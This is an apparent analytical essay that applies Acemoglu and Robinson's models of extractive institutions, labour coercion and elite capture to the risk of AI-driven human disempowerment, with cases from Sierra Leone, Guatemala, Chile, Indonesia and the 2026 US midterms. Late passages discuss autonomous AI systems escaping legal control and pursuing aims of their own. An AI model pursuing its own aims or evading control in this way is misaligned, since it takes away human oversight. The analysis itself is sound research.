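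Averaging across cases is not a problem for AI-driven disempowerment, since there is only one world. But if people lost influence over the economy and gained some over the state, whether their overall influence had fallen would depend on how much weight each was given.

Researchers can test the individual links in the loop. They could check whether politicians give less attention to regions where AI has displaced many workers, or whether an agency that has handed decisions to AI can take them back when it wants to. Development economists often work this way, for example by testing whether better-fed farmers produce more. Such links are necessary for a trap but not sufficient. Even if they proved strong enough to create a trap, nobody would know where the threshold was until some society had crossed it and failed to return.

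## How extractive politics and extractive economies sustain each other

*Why Nations Fail* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2012) gives the best-known account of a political trap, the *vicious circle*. Kraay and McKenzie left political traps out of their survey of poor countries. Where nothing checks the people in power, they write economic rules that enrich themselves, then spend the proceeds on private armies, judges and rigged elections, which keeps them in power. Control of the state becomes worth fighting over, and whoever wins it has good reason to keep the rules that make it valuable.

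Acemoglu and Robinson also describe a *virtuous circle*, in which widely shared power protects open markets and open markets help to keep power widely shared. In a 2012 lecture on the book, they presented the two circles in a table. Countries whose politics and economy are both extractive or both inclusive stay as they are, while mixed cases move towards one or the other. This describes a trap with two stable states, though the theory does not specify the threshold between them.

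### New rulers in Sierra Leone

Britain governed the interior of Sierra Leone through *paramount chiefs*, who held office for life, collected taxes and judged disputes. From 1949, farmers had to sell their crops to a marketing board, supposedly to shield them from swings in world prices. The board underpaid them so much that it amounted to a heavy tax.

The governments that followed independence in 1961 kept both the chiefs and the board. Cocoa farmers received 48% of the world price in the mid-1960s and 19% in 1985, and farmers often got as little as 10% in between. Siaka Stevens, who had beaten the chiefs' party in the 1967 election, ruled for most of that time. He spent the money taken from farmers on himself, his associates and political support. He distrusted the army, which had at first kept him out of office, so he shrank it and built up his own paramilitary units, including the Internal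 Security Unit, whose initials people read as "I Shoot U". The money taken from farmers therefore paid for the patronage and force that kept this system in place.

Stevens kept the chiefs, although he was a trade unionist with no ties to the chiefly families. *Indirect Rule and State Weakness in Africa* (Acemoglu, Chaves and colleagues, 2016) explains that chiefs controlled land and courts, so they could deliver votes. Of the 50 members elected in 1957, 44 had supported the chiefs' party. Stevens removed chiefs he disliked and had the rest work for his own party. Ever since, chiefs have customarily declared loyalty to whichever government is in office. Many villagers accept this because they trust officials from the capital even less than they trust the chiefs.

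Other new rulers did dismantle the institutions they inherited. In *Why Nations Fail*, Acemoglu and Robinson count Ghana among the countries where rule through chiefs survived independence, but four years later they and their colleagues described the opposite. Kwame Nkrumah's government in Ghana took away the chiefs' judicial powers and replaced hundreds of chiefs. In 1966 Milton Obote drove the king of Buganda, the largest of Uganda's old kingdoms, into exile. These traditional rulers had large followings, which made it too dangerous to govern through them, whereas Sierra Leone's chiefs were weak enough to control. Challengers who win power seem to keep the old institutions only when they can do so safely.

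Ghana and Uganda did not escape extraction, though. Without the chiefs, both governments leaned more heavily on their armies, and the armies overthrew them.

### The same families in Guatemala

In Guatemala, the elite itself survived. The sociologist Marta Casaús Arzú identified 22 families, tied by marriage to another 26, that had controlled the country's wealth and politics since 1531. When Ramiro De León Carpio became president in 1993, he and his ministers of finance and development were all descendants of the Spanish conquerors.

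Guatemala is a clear example of how people with power write the rules that enrich them. Until 1871, a merchants' guild called the Consulado was responsible for the country's roads and ports. It controlled the Caribbean ports and did nothing about a proposed Pacific port, which would have broken its hold on foreign trade. After coffee became profitable, a group calling themselves Liberals overthrew the government, but largely the same families stayed in charge. The new government abolished the guild and reorganised the economy around coffee.

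Growing coffee required land and workers. Between 1871 and 1883, nearly a million acres, mostly indigenous communal land and frontier land, passed to the elite. Decree 177 of 1877 allowed a landowner to request up to sixty workers for fifteen days, or thirty days if the farm was outside the workers' department, and to renew the request. Workers who had not recently served could avoid this draft only by showing that they owed an employer money, and indebted workers could not leave without that employer's permission. Vagrancy laws covered people without jobs and stayed in force until 1945.

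Costa Rica and Colombia grew their coffee mainly on small farms, so the crop itself does not explain Guatemala's land seizures and forced labour. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute these to the concentration of political power in Guatemala's elite. Two well-chosen cases can illustrate such a claim but hardly test it, and economists still dispute the statistical evidence that institutions cause prosperity.

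### Roosevelt's judges and Perón's

The leading example of the virtuous circle is Franklin Roosevelt's failed attempt to enlarge the Supreme Court. In 1937, newly re-elected with 61% of the vote, he asked Congress for up to six additional judges because the existing ones kept striking down his laws. His party had large majorities in both houses, but the Senate voted 70 to 20 to send the bill back to committee, which removed the provision for extra judges. In Argentina, by contrast, Juan Perón's supporters impeached three judges in his first term after a fourth had resigned, and Perón appointed four new ones. Later Argentine presidents and juntas also picked their own courts.

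Acemoglu and Robinson give several reasons for such differences. Where many groups share power, each fears that a president who can crush one of them will crush the others next. An open economy also leaves less to gain from seizing the state. A free press warns people in time, as American journalists did about the oil and railway monopolies around 1900.

The first of these explanations is nearly circular. Acemoglu and Robinson call the ability to resist power grabs the true measure of *pluralism*, their word for widely shared power. But if we identify pluralism by a country's resistance to power grabs, we can't also use it to explain that resistance. It would help to measure how widely a country shares power before anyone tries to grab it.

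### When a ruler blocks a useful technology

The rulers of Russia and Austria-Hungary opposed railways and factories, even though they could have taxed the wealth these would create. Their opposition is harder to explain than that of a guild to a port that took its trade. Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, argue that such rulers feared for their power more than for their income. A group that stays in power can always claim a share of the gains from a new technology, but if it loses power because of the technology, nobody can credibly promise to compensate it later.

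In their model, a ruler decides whether to adopt a technology that multiplies output by *α*, which is greater than 1. Citizens then learn the cost of replacing the ruler and decide whether to do it. A new ruler always adopts the technology. Citizens therefore replace a ruler who has adopted it only if the cost is negative, for instance because the ruler is incompetent. They replace a ruler who has blocked it if the cost is less than the gain they are missing, *α* − 1.

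As a share of output, the cost of replacing the ruler averages *μ* after adoption and *γμ* after blocking, and in each case it is equally likely to fall anywhere within half a unit of that average. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that *γ* is at least 1, because new technology unsettles an order that the ruler has learned to control. It may enrich rivals, for example, or move unrest to places where the ruler has no troops. The ruler's chance of staying in power is then

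- ½ + *μ* after adopting
- ½ + *γμ* − (*α* − 1) after blocking,

with neither allowed to go below 0 or above 1. Staying in power is worth *α* times as much with the technology as without it. So the ruler blocks it if the chance of survival after blocking is more than *α* times the chance after adopting. As long as both chances lie between 0 and 1, this means

*γ* > *α* + 3(*α* − 1)/(2*μ*).

Suppose the technology raises output by 10%, so *α* is 1.1, and *γ* is 3.

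| Ruler's advantage *μ* | Survival after adopting | The same, times 1.1 | Survival after blocking | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.40 | adopt |
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 1.00 | block |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.00 | adopt |

A ruler with no advantage over rivals can't withhold a 10% gain from the citizens and expect to stay in power. A ruler whom nobody can remove has no reason to forgo the extra revenue. A ruler between these extremes would, by allowing progress, trade a certain hold on power for a 70% chance of collecting 10% more. With these numbers, the ruler does better by blocking when *μ* is between about 0.08 and 0.41. More political competition can therefore make a ruler who was completely secure more hostile to progress.

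Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why industry spread so unevenly. In 1860 Britain's industrial output per person was eight times Russia's. They argue that British aristocrats were secure enough to allow factories and American politicians were too exposed to political competition to stop them, while Russian and Austrian elites were in between and blocked them. They call these interpretations speculative. Nobody has measured *μ* for any of these countries, and because the model predicts adoption when *μ* is either very high or very low, it can be made to fit almost any country that industrialised.

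Two extensions of the model are relevant to AI. Rulers are more likely to block new technology if they have income that does not grow with it, such as feudal dues, because they would lose that income along with their office. A threat of foreign invasion makes them less likely to block it, since a richer country is harder to conquer. In the example, when the threat is serious, rulers benefit from blocking only in a narrower range, between 0.11 and 0.33.

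### When an employer uses force

Guatemala's planters wanted cheap labour at a time when coffee was making labour more valuable. Economic historians have long disagreed about how a shortage of workers affects forced labour. Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that scarcity encourages slavery and serfdom, because free workers would be expensive. Others thought it weakens serfdom, because serfs then have better alternatives. *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) presents a model in which both effects occur.

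An employer offers a job to a worker who owns nothing and so cannot pay a fine. Harder work makes a good harvest more likely, and the employer pays a wage only when the harvest is good. The employer can also spend money on "guns", which stand for armed guards, confiscated identity papers, friendly courts and other means of coercion. A worker who refuses the job suffers harm *g* before escaping to the best alternative, worth *u*. Refusing is therefore worth *u* − *g*, and each extra unit of *g* lets the employer cut the wage for a good harvest by one unit.

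That saving matters more when good harvests are frequent. A threat that takes $10 off the wage paid after a good harvest saves $9 on average if nine harvests in ten succeed, but only $3 if three in ten do. Effort makes good harvests more likely, so employers who want a lot of effort use more force. A higher crop price makes effort more valuable and so increases coercion.

Workers with better alternatives face less coercion, even though the employer could respond by buying more guns. Getting them to work hard is expensive, so the employer settles for less effort. The employer then pays the wage less often and so gains less from each threat.

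When workers become scarce, crop prices rise and other employers offer workers more. Coercion increases if the value of what a worker produces rises more than the value of the worker's alternatives. That may be why serfdom declined in much of western Europe after the Black Death but tightened in eastern Europe, where serfs had few towns to flee to and landowners sold grain to the West. In Guatemala, the coffee boom raised the value of labour, while the land seizures took away the main alternative to working on an estate.

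A worker's alternative to staying also depends on what other employers do, since a runaway may end up with another employer who uses force. Each unit of average coercion in the economy lowers the value of leaving by one unit if the chance of ending up with such an employer is 50%, and by four units if it is 80%. Coercion on one estate therefore makes coercion on others more profitable, and the model can have more than one equilibrium, as with the shoe factories that needed one another's customers.

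The evidence on scarcity is thin. *Contagious Coercion* (2023), a study of plague and serfdom in the Baltics, describes itself as the first known causal test of how scarcity affects forced labour. The model also leaves out most of the politics. Each employer buys its own guns, whereas in Guatemala the state drafted the workers. Acemoglu and Wolitzky acknowledge this and regard their model as a step towards a theory of when employers can get the state to coerce workers for them.

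### What AI would leave to extract

Acemoglu and Wolitzky assume throughout that a worker's output is worth more than the worker's alternative plus the cost of getting any effort. That assumption would no longer hold if machines picked coffee cheaply enough. Decree 177 and South Africa's Colour Bar would then have no purpose, and workers would lose the leverage of being needed.

Coercion could increase before that point, because in the model it rises when workers' alternatives get worse. If AI takes over office work before machines can do farm work or domestic service cheaply, people in those jobs will have fewer other jobs to move to, and their employers will gain more from coercing them. This follows from the model, and no one has observed it. It suggests that the order in which AI replaces jobs matters, as well as the total number it replaces.

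Land is different, because its value does not depend on the people living there. A planter with machines would still have wanted the million acres, and would have had even less reason to tolerate villages on them. The value of licences and monopolies depends partly on the population. Carlos Slim's telephone company was valuable because millions of Mexicans could pay their phone bills. A monopoly on selling to people without incomes is worth little, so its holder would have to sell to the state, to other companies or to the rich.

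Control of computing power looks more durable, since companies and governments would need it even if households could not pay. Sierra Leone's diamonds, by comparison, lay in river gravel, where anyone with a pan could look for them, yet the colonial government gave one company a monopoly over the whole territory and let it raise a private army. By the 1950s, thousands of illegal miners had overwhelmed that army. Australia's gold was just as easy to reach, but the authorities there let anyone dig for an annual fee. The diggers became a political force and helped win universal suffrage and the secret ballot.

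Large data centres are much easier to guard than a river. AI models that people can copy and run on their own computers are more like the river gravel, which was hard to guard. But the type of deposit did not determine who could mine it, since two British colonies with similar deposits made opposite rules. The diggers also had influence partly because there were so many of them. Open access to computing power might not create a similar group, because a company with many AI workers still has only its owners to vote.

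AI could also strengthen the link between wealth and force. Stevens needed armed men but also had to fear them, and in 1992 some thirty soldiers overthrew his chosen successor. A ruler with automated security forces would not have that problem as long as they obeyed. Automation would also weaken the virtuous circle. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that Britain's elite accepted democracy partly because widespread repression would have cost it a great deal in an open, growing economy. Repression costs less if production no longer depends on the people being repressed. Congress acted in 1937 out of fear of handing a president a weapon that he could turn on anyone. That fear might survive automation because it does not depend on labour.

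### Whether incumbents would block AI

Acemoglu's writing on AI is mostly about work. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) reports that he thinks developers put too much effort into replacing workers and too little into helping them. He warns of "so-so automation", which is good enough for firms to adopt but does little for productivity. In the blocking model, a ruler who fears losing power would refuse a technology with so small a gain. More capable AI offers a larger gain, so the ruler would give up more by refusing it.

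That reasoning still depends on new technology making rulers easier to remove. AI used for surveillance and policing could make them harder to remove, which in the model means a *γ* below 1. If *γ* is 0.5, the ruler with an advantage of 0.2 survives with a probability of 0.7 after adopting AI and 0.6 after refusing it, even if AI adds nothing to output, and so has a reason to adopt it without any economic benefit.

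Incumbents may well use AI themselves while keeping it from others. Britain extended a railway into southern Sierra Leone to get troops to a rebellious region quickly. By 1967 the same line carried coffee and cocoa for farmers who had voted against Stevens, so he pulled it up and sold the track. A government could similarly run AI in its own ministries while restricting which AI systems opposition parties and newspapers may use.

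Rulers might also lose interest in schools. Educated workers make industry more productive, which in the 2006 model gives rulers a reason to welcome it. But Acemoglu and Robinson note that education may also help people organise against their rulers. If AI does the skilled work, education adds less to productivity but may still help people organise.

The rulers discussed so far fear other people. Harré points out that Acemoglu treats AI as a means of production, not as something that acts on its own, but a ruler might also fear being replaced by AI. A model by Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, summarised in Acemoglu and Robinson's lecture, shows how this fear could affect a ruler's choices. In the model, an absolutist elite would most like a constitutional monarchy, but that would give the middle class the power to introduce full democracy, which the elite likes least. A short-sighted elite accepts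 the constitution and ends up with democracy, while a far-sighted elite refuses the constitution to avoid that outcome.

Political leaders might similarly want AI to advise them but prefer no AI to one that decides for them. If they expected an advisory AI to end up making the decisions, they would have reason to refuse it from the start. This is a serious objection to the idea that elites would drift into losing control, but it holds only if they foresee the later steps and are in a position to refuse. Russia's rulers saw the danger in factories and kept them out for decades, but after losing the Crimean War to more advanced powers, they decided they needed industry. Industrialization brought unrest to the cities and, in 1905, a revolution.

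## How elites keep power after the formal rules change

Slavery ended in the American South in 1865, and black men won the right to vote soon afterwards. But the planters still owned the land, black labourers still worked it for very little, and the region stayed poor until after the Second World War. Much of Latin America went through independence, elections and new constitutions while large landowners kept control of rural labour. Acemoglu and Robinson (2008), in *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions*, try to explain why such large political changes can leave the economy much the same. They argue that an elite that loses de jure power has a reason to gain more de facto power through lobbying, bribes, control of political parties or armed men. If AI takes away people's leverage as workers, the vote may be most of the power they have left, so it matters how easily elites can use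 money to cancel it.

### How spending cancels the vote

In the model, an elite of *M* landowners faces many workers. Each landowner spends *θ* per period on power for the group. The elite's power is *φMθ*, where *φ* is the power that one unit of money buys. The workers' power is *ω*, a random number that reflects how well they happen to organise in that period. In a democracy they also get a fixed bonus *η* from the vote. The stronger side sets the labour rules for the current period and decides whether the next one will be democratic. Landowners choose their spending before they know *ω*.

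The elite wins if *ω* turns out smaller than the elite's lead. That lead is *φMθ*(N) in a nondemocracy and *φMθ*(D) − *η* in a democracy. Each landowner keeps spending until one more unit of money brings back exactly one unit:

*φf*(lead) × (value of winning) = 1.

Here *f*(lead) measures how likely *ω* is to fall close to the lead, so *φf*(lead) is how much one more unit raises the chance of winning. Winning is worth the same under both regimes, because it always brings cheap labour now and a nondemocracy next period. Money also costs the same under both. Returns to spending are falling at the point where landowners stop, and only one lead satisfies the equation there. The lead must therefore be the same in both regimes:

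*φMθ*(D) − *η* = *φMθ*(N), or *θ*(D) = *θ*(N) + *η*/(*φM*).

The landowners spend just enough extra to cancel the advantage democracy gives the workers. Their lead and their chance of winning therefore stay the same, so democracy makes labour rules that favour workers no more likely.

### Ten landowners

Acemoglu and Robinson's 2006 version of the paper includes land and wages, so it is easy to illustrate with numbers. Suppose there is one unit each of land (*L*) and labour, and output is 2√*L*, or 2. In a competitive market, workers earn 1 and landowners keep 1. If landowners control the rules, they can push the wage down to 0.4, which is what workers could earn on their own, and keep 1.6. Repression gains them 0.6 per unit of land, or 0.06 each if there are ten landowners.

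With *η* = 0.5, *φ* = 1 and *M* = 10, each landowner spends 0.5/10 = 0.05 more in a democracy. Each is therefore better off by 0.05 in a nondemocracy, since nothing else differs. If landowners value next period at 80% of this one, winning is worth 0.06 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.10 to each of them. The chance of winning depends on how much *ω* varies. The table assumes that *ω* is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02.

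| | Nondemocracy | Democracy |
|---|---|---|
| Spending per landowner | 0.002 | 0.052 |
| Spending by all ten | 0.024 | 0.524 |
| Workers' bonus from the vote | 0 | 0.500 |
| Elite's lead | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| Chance that the elite wins | 88% | 88% |

In the democracy, each landowner spends 0.052 on maintaining repression, which uses up nearly all of the average gain of 0.053 from cheap labour. The spending is worthwhile because the next period may be a nondemocracy, when power is cheap. The workers are no better off than before, and the landowners are worse off. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that such waste may be one reason many democracies have had disappointing growth.

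A stronger vote can even backfire. If *η* doubles to 1, landowners fear democracy more, spend more to avoid it, and win 92% of the time. A smaller elite also wins more often, because each member has more at stake and is less tempted to leave the spending to others. Five landowners would win 95% of the time.

The 2008 version also lets workers spend money on power. But if a thousand workers share the 0.6 at stake, each stands to gain 0.0006, a hundredth of what each landowner does. Leaving the future aside, a worker's money would have to buy a hundred times as much power as a landowner's before it made sense to spend any.

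### When democracy does change the outcome

The exact equality holds only if each additional unit of spending costs the same as the last and democracy adds a fixed amount to the workers' power. The finding that elites offset part of what they lose is more robust.

They offset less if money buys less power in a democracy, for example because courts punish bribery or the police break up private armies. If money buys half as much power in the example's democracy, the elite wins 82% of the time there and 93% of the time in a nondemocracy, where it now fights harder to avoid elections. Each regime becomes more likely to persist, so the current regime again affects which one comes next.

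Rules that take time to reverse have a similar effect. An elite in a democracy has less to gain from retaking power if it can at first restore only part of the old labour system. But here too, an elite that already rules becomes harder to remove.

A large enough bonus can make the elite give up. In the example, this could already happen at *η* = 0.5, depending on what landowners expect of one another. If each expects the others to pay, paying 0.052 makes sense. If each expects the others to pay nothing, a lone landowner would have to spend nearly 0.5 to have any chance, and even permanent cheap labour is worth only 0.30 to one person, so nobody pays and democracy lasts. Acemoglu and Robinson's main result excludes this outcome by assuming that a landowner would start paying even if nobody else did, which in this example would require *η* to be below about 0.012. The model therefore gives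 a reason to make democratic rights strong, but it also suggests that strengthening them a little may only provoke a more expensive fight.

### Captured democracy

In the basic model, whoever wins can change both the labour rules and the regime. Acemoglu and Robinson also consider what happens if abolishing a democracy takes more power than changing its economic rules. An elite with only a small advantage in power then gets the labour rules it wants but has to accept elections. They call this outcome *captured democracy*, in which democracy survives but its economic rules continue to favour the elite.

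In this version, the landowning elite gets the labour policy it wants more often in a democracy than in a nondemocracy. Extra spending does little to protect a nondemocracy, which is already fairly safe because workers would also need a large lead to overthrow it. In a democracy, extra spending does more to bring the old regime back, so the elite spends more than it needs to offset the workers' bonus. Even when it fails to abolish elections, it has often bought enough power to keep wages down.

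Workers defend such a democracy only because it gives them other benefits, such as public services they prefer. Without those benefits, they would be better off in the nondemocracy. This odd conclusion depends on assuming that higher values of *ω* are always less likely than lower ones. If that is false, the elite may get its way less often in a democracy, though still some of the time.

Some writers on AI expect something like captured democracy, in which elections continue but decide little. In the model, however, someone has to keep paying for the capture, and if the payments stop, elections regain their influence.

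### The American South after slavery

Acemoglu and Robinson's main example is the Southern planters. Of 236 families in the planter elite of five Alabama counties, 101 were still in it in 1870. Families had stayed in the elite at a similar rate in the decade before the Civil War. The planters blocked proposals to give land to the people they had enslaved, and got their own men into the Freedmen's Bureau, the federal agency that supervised the former slaves. Alabama's legislature passed a vagrancy law and a law against "enticing" labourers away from their employers, and the Ku Klux Klan terrorised black workers who tried to leave the plantations.

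Union troops protected black voters for a time. After the troops withdrew in 1877, Southern states introduced poll taxes and literacy tests that took the vote from most black men and many poor whites. In 1936 a Mississippi sharecropper told a federal official that the politician, the judge and the sheriff were all landlords. Income per person in the South fell from about 70% of the American average before the Civil War to about half, and stayed there until the 1940s.

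Acemoglu and Robinson present the American South as an illustration, not a test. It fits the basic model well up to 1877, when an elite without much formal power used money and violence to get it back. After that, the South is a poor example of captured democracy, because most of the workers could no longer vote. The model also has only two labour systems, one good for workers and one bad, so slavery and badly paid farm work count as the same system, although they were not the same to former slaves.

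The end of this system is more relevant to AI. Planters began using mechanical cotton pickers in 1949, and within about ten years machines picked half the crop in the main cotton states. Black Southerners had been leaving in large numbers since the 1940s. It is unclear how much the machines made planters willing to let workers leave, and how much the loss of workers led planters to buy machines. Either way, planters had less to gain from keeping workers, just as the civil rights movement and the Voting Rights Act of 1965 made it harder to keep them. The South then began to catch up quickly with the rest of the country.

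The people who left the cotton fields, however, could move to cities that needed labour. If AI replaced workers everywhere at about the same time, those workers would have no such place to go.

### When Chilean landlords could no longer see the ballot

Until 1958, Chile's parties printed their own ballot papers. A farm worker who wanted to vote Socialist had to ask for the Socialist ballot, and landlords commonly took their employees to the polls. Landlords had most control over *inquilinos*, permanent workers who lived on the estate. Most inquilino families thought they were better off there than as migrant labourers or in the northern nitrate fields, so the threat of expulsion was usually enough to control their votes.

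*Land and Power* (Baland and Robinson, 2008) explains why landlords could control their workers' votes cheaply. Employers who can't watch their workers all day may pay them more than they could earn elsewhere, to give them a reason to work hard. Because the workers don't want to lose those jobs, the employer can also demand their votes for little extra. A party could then buy the votes from one landlord for less than it would cost to buy them from each voter.

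In May 1958 Chile introduced a single official ballot paper listing all the parties. Baland and Robinson compared the parliamentary elections of 1957 and 1965 in 246 of Chile's 295 communes. The vote share of the right-wing parties, which landowners supported, fell by 16.2 percentage points in communes with few inquilinos (resident estate workers) and by 30.3 points in communes with many. In Colchagua province it fell from 70.2% to 22.5%. Before the reform, communes with more inquilinos had voted much further to the right, but by 1965 this difference had disappeared.

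The right was also losing ground for other reasons, since it fell by 16 points even where there were few inquilinos. The Christian Democrats were rising and courting rural voters, which may explain part of the remaining 14 points, though it's hard to see how they could have won over inquilinos whose landlords still saw the ballots. Many new voters also registered in these years, and Baland and Robinson have no record of how many were inquilinos, so they repeat the analysis under different assumptions about who registered.

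A later study, whose abstract Bellemare quotes in *Land and Politics*, supports their interpretation. After the reform, land prices fell by about 26% in areas where landlords had relied on such workers, apparently because buyers had been paying for the workers' votes as well as the land.

The Chilean reform succeeded because it went beyond formal rights, which many people already had, and broke the link between wealth and votes. In the model, breaking that link means reducing *φ* in a democracy.

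Employers that replace their workers with AI can no longer control those workers' votes by threatening to fire them, which could make voters freer. But if people live on payments from a government or a company, whoever controls the payments could threaten to withdraw them. A secret ballot should protect against this as long as it stays secret. An AI system that could reliably infer how people voted from their messages and purchases would undo part of what Chile achieved by introducing an effective secret ballot in 1958.

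### Mayors who stayed on in Indonesia

Indonesia offers a cleaner test, because chance determined how long the old elite had to prepare. General Soeharto, who had ruled since 1965, fell unexpectedly in May 1998. The transitional government let the district mayors he had appointed finish their five-year terms. Those terms had begun in different years, so some districts soon got a new mayor and others kept the old one for years. *The Non-Democratic Roots of Elite Capture* (Martinez-Bravo, Mukherjee and Stegmann, 2017) found that when the terms ended was unrelated to the districts' earlier public services, economic conditions or support for Soeharto's party, Golkar.

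About a decade later, long after all these mayors' terms had expired, the districts that had kept them longest were 30% more likely to have a mayor with close ties to the old regime. They also gave Golkar more votes, had less competitive mayoral elections and provided worse health care and schooling. Firms there were more likely to report that soldiers and police regularly extorted money from them.

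Martinez-Bravo and colleagues explain these results with an adapted version of the 2008 model. A mayor could hand out contracts and jobs and make deals with local army units and criminal gangs. The army helped the old elite win elections and in return could carry on its illegal business undisturbed. The longer a mayor stayed in office, the more of these alliances the mayor's circle could build.

Indonesia offers better evidence than either the South or Chile that elites buy power to make up for what they lose under democracy. But it counts against the stronger claim that they make up for all of it, because then districts that replaced their mayors early would have ended up no different from the others. The findings also depart from the basic model, in which the elite has to buy its power again each period. In Indonesia, the alliances outlasted the mayors who had made them.

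This suggests that it matters who holds office while AI spreads. If officials have a few more years to choose suppliers, place allies and decide who gets access to the best systems, the effects could last long after they leave. A gradual transition may therefore favour those already in power, even though it gives everyone else more time to respond.

### What the elite would still be fighting for

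Landowners profit from labour repression because it lets them pay less than the competitive wage. If AI did their work so cheaply that the competitive wage fell from 1 to 0.4, the landowners would gain nothing by repressing wages. In the example, they would then stop spending on politics, and chance would largely determine how often the workers won power.

But workers who held power would then gain little from a competitive labour market and would want a share of the owners' income instead. Acemoglu and Robinson note that their model also covers conflict over redistribution. If output is still 2 and wages are 0.4, owners receive 1.6. A government would have to tax the owners by 0.6 to restore the workers' old income of 1, so the owners would stand to lose as much as before.

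The owners could have far more to defend if AI also made the economy larger. If output rose tenfold to 20 while wages stayed at 0.4, a tax of only 10% on the owners' income would cost them 1.96, more than three times the original prize. The model would then predict more political spending. The effect might be weaker in practice because people that rich might care less about each additional unit of money, whereas in the model every unit is equally valuable, however much someone already has.

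Planters needed sheriffs and Klansmen, and Indonesian mayors needed soldiers and gangs. If AI systems could do more of the persuading, monitoring and intimidating, the same political spending would buy more power, so *φ* would rise. Doubling *φ* in the original example raises the elite's chance of winning from 88% to 94% and halves the additional amount each member has to spend in a democracy. If a few companies controlled AI, fewer people would also have to agree on what to do and share the cost.

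The same tools might help citizens, who lose in the model mainly because each has too little at stake to act. An AI system that found people with the same complaint, drafted their petitions and negotiated for them would make it easier for them to organise. That would raise *ω*, or *η* if it worked through parties and elections. But organising could help workers whom nobody needs only through votes, since their strikes would still fail. The benefit to citizens therefore depends heavily on whether elections still decide anything.

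In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, Veitch (2025) doubts that either side would keep control. Veitch argues that autonomous AI systems are escaping legal control because they are not legal persons and don't fear punishment, and that governments weaken themselves by building such systems into their basic work. In Veitch's view, authoritarian states are as vulnerable to this as they are to a market crash or to pollution from abroad. This would make a dictator who relied on AI less secure.

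The legal part of this argument is weak, because states can control things that don't fear punishment. They can fine the owner of a chemical plant, for example, or shut the plant down. The political part is stronger, because shutting an AI system down becomes harder once ministries and armies depend on it. Acemoglu and Robinson's model doesn't allow for this possibility, because it has only two sides, the elite and the citizens, and any power that one loses goes to the other. If AI systems pursued aims of their own, an elite could outspend the citizens and still not end up in power.

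### AI money in the 2026 midterms

The American elections of November 2026 gave an early indication of how much influence AI money buys. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) puts spending by AI-focused super PACs, campaign groups that may spend without limit, at $72.3 million. Leading the Future, the main network opposing strict regulation, relied on very few donors. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman gave another $25 million. Under the model, such a small group with a great deal at stake should have strong political influence.

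Most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed lost, including the South Carolina candidate who was their biggest bet of the general election (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Voters also voted against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres. In June, Fortune (2026) had reported that AI companies were getting very little for their money across 35 elections.

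This is some evidence that money doesn't easily cancel votes, but it is an imperfect test. Groups that wanted more regulation or campaigned against the industry spent $44.4 million, compared with $27.9 million on the industry's side. Some of the money for regulation came from another AI company, Anthropic. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) quotes the researcher Molly White, who thinks the political contest mirrors the commercial one between OpenAI and Anthropic. This elite was partly spending against itself, unlike the landowners in the model, who all want the same thing.

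Many of the losing Republicans would probably have lost anyway, because the Democrats won by a landslide. In an exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. But in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) judges that AI did not decide people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. Hashim still expects the result to make strong AI legislation much more likely.

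If Acemoglu and Robinson are right, an elite that has just lost formal power will spend more, though not necessarily on elections. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that AI super PACs changed tactics before the election because of a backlash in both parties. What happens to AI bills in the new Congress will be better evidence of the industry's de facto power than the election was.

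## Whether institutions are the cause of prosperity and decline

Rich countries mostly have independent courts and secure property rights, and poor countries often have neither. This does not prove that institutions make countries rich. Good courts are expensive, so the wealth may have come first, or an educated population may have produced both. The theory of extractive institutions depends on institutions affecting prosperity. The best-known attempt to prove that they do uses records of deaths among European soldiers, sailors and bishops in the colonies.

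### From settler deaths to present incomes

Some colonies were far more dangerous for Europeans than others. In one early settlement in Sierra Leone, 46% of the Europeans died in the first year. A British committee choosing where to send convicts rejected an island in the Gambia River because it judged the death rate too high even for convicts, who went to Australia instead.

*The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, 2001) traces differences in countries' institutions to the death rates of European settlers. Where Europeans could survive, they settled in large numbers and wanted the rights they had at home. Australia's settlers, many of them former convicts, demanded jury trials and elections, and Britain eventually gave way. Where death rates were high, as in the Belgian Congo, a few officials ruled and mainly shipped out wealth. At independence,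 local elites took over the existing state. Settler mortality should therefore predict how well a country protects property today and, through that, how rich it is.

Settler mortality serves here as an *instrumental variable*, something that shifts the supposed cause for reasons unrelated to the outcome, much as a lottery would. It must affect the supposed cause, here institutions, and researchers can check this in the data. It must also have no link to the outcome, here income, except through institutions. Researchers can't fully test this second condition, so they have to argue for it, and much of the dispute is about whether it holds.

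The main sample covers 64 former colonies. The measure of institutions is a consultancy's rating, from 0 to 10, of how safe investments were from expropriation between 1985 and 1995. On average, a country where the settler death rate was twice as high as in another scores 0.423 points lower, and the logarithm of its income is 0.397 lower, which makes it about a third poorer. If mortality affects income only through institutions, the difference in ratings accounts for the whole difference in income, so one additional point raises the logarithm of income by 0.397/0.423, or 0.94, with a standard error of 0.16.

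Chile was over eleven times as rich as Nigeria. By this estimate, raising Nigeria's institutions to Chile's level could increase Nigeria's income as much as sevenfold in the long run. The working paper, also titled *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, 2000), attributed about three quarters of the income differences among former colonies to institutions.

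The plain correlation between institutions and income gives only 0.52 per point. If rich countries had better institutions simply because they were rich, this figure would overstate the effect of institutions and the corrected estimate would be smaller, but it is nearly twice as large. Acemoglu and colleagues attribute the gap to measurement error, since a single rating captures the relevant institutions poorly and so weakens the correlation. That is plausible, but the corrected estimate would also be too large if settler mortality were linked to low incomes for some reason other than institutions. If doubling settler mortality lowered present incomes by 16% in some other way, the true effect of institutions would be 0.52 per point.

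### Death rates from other countries

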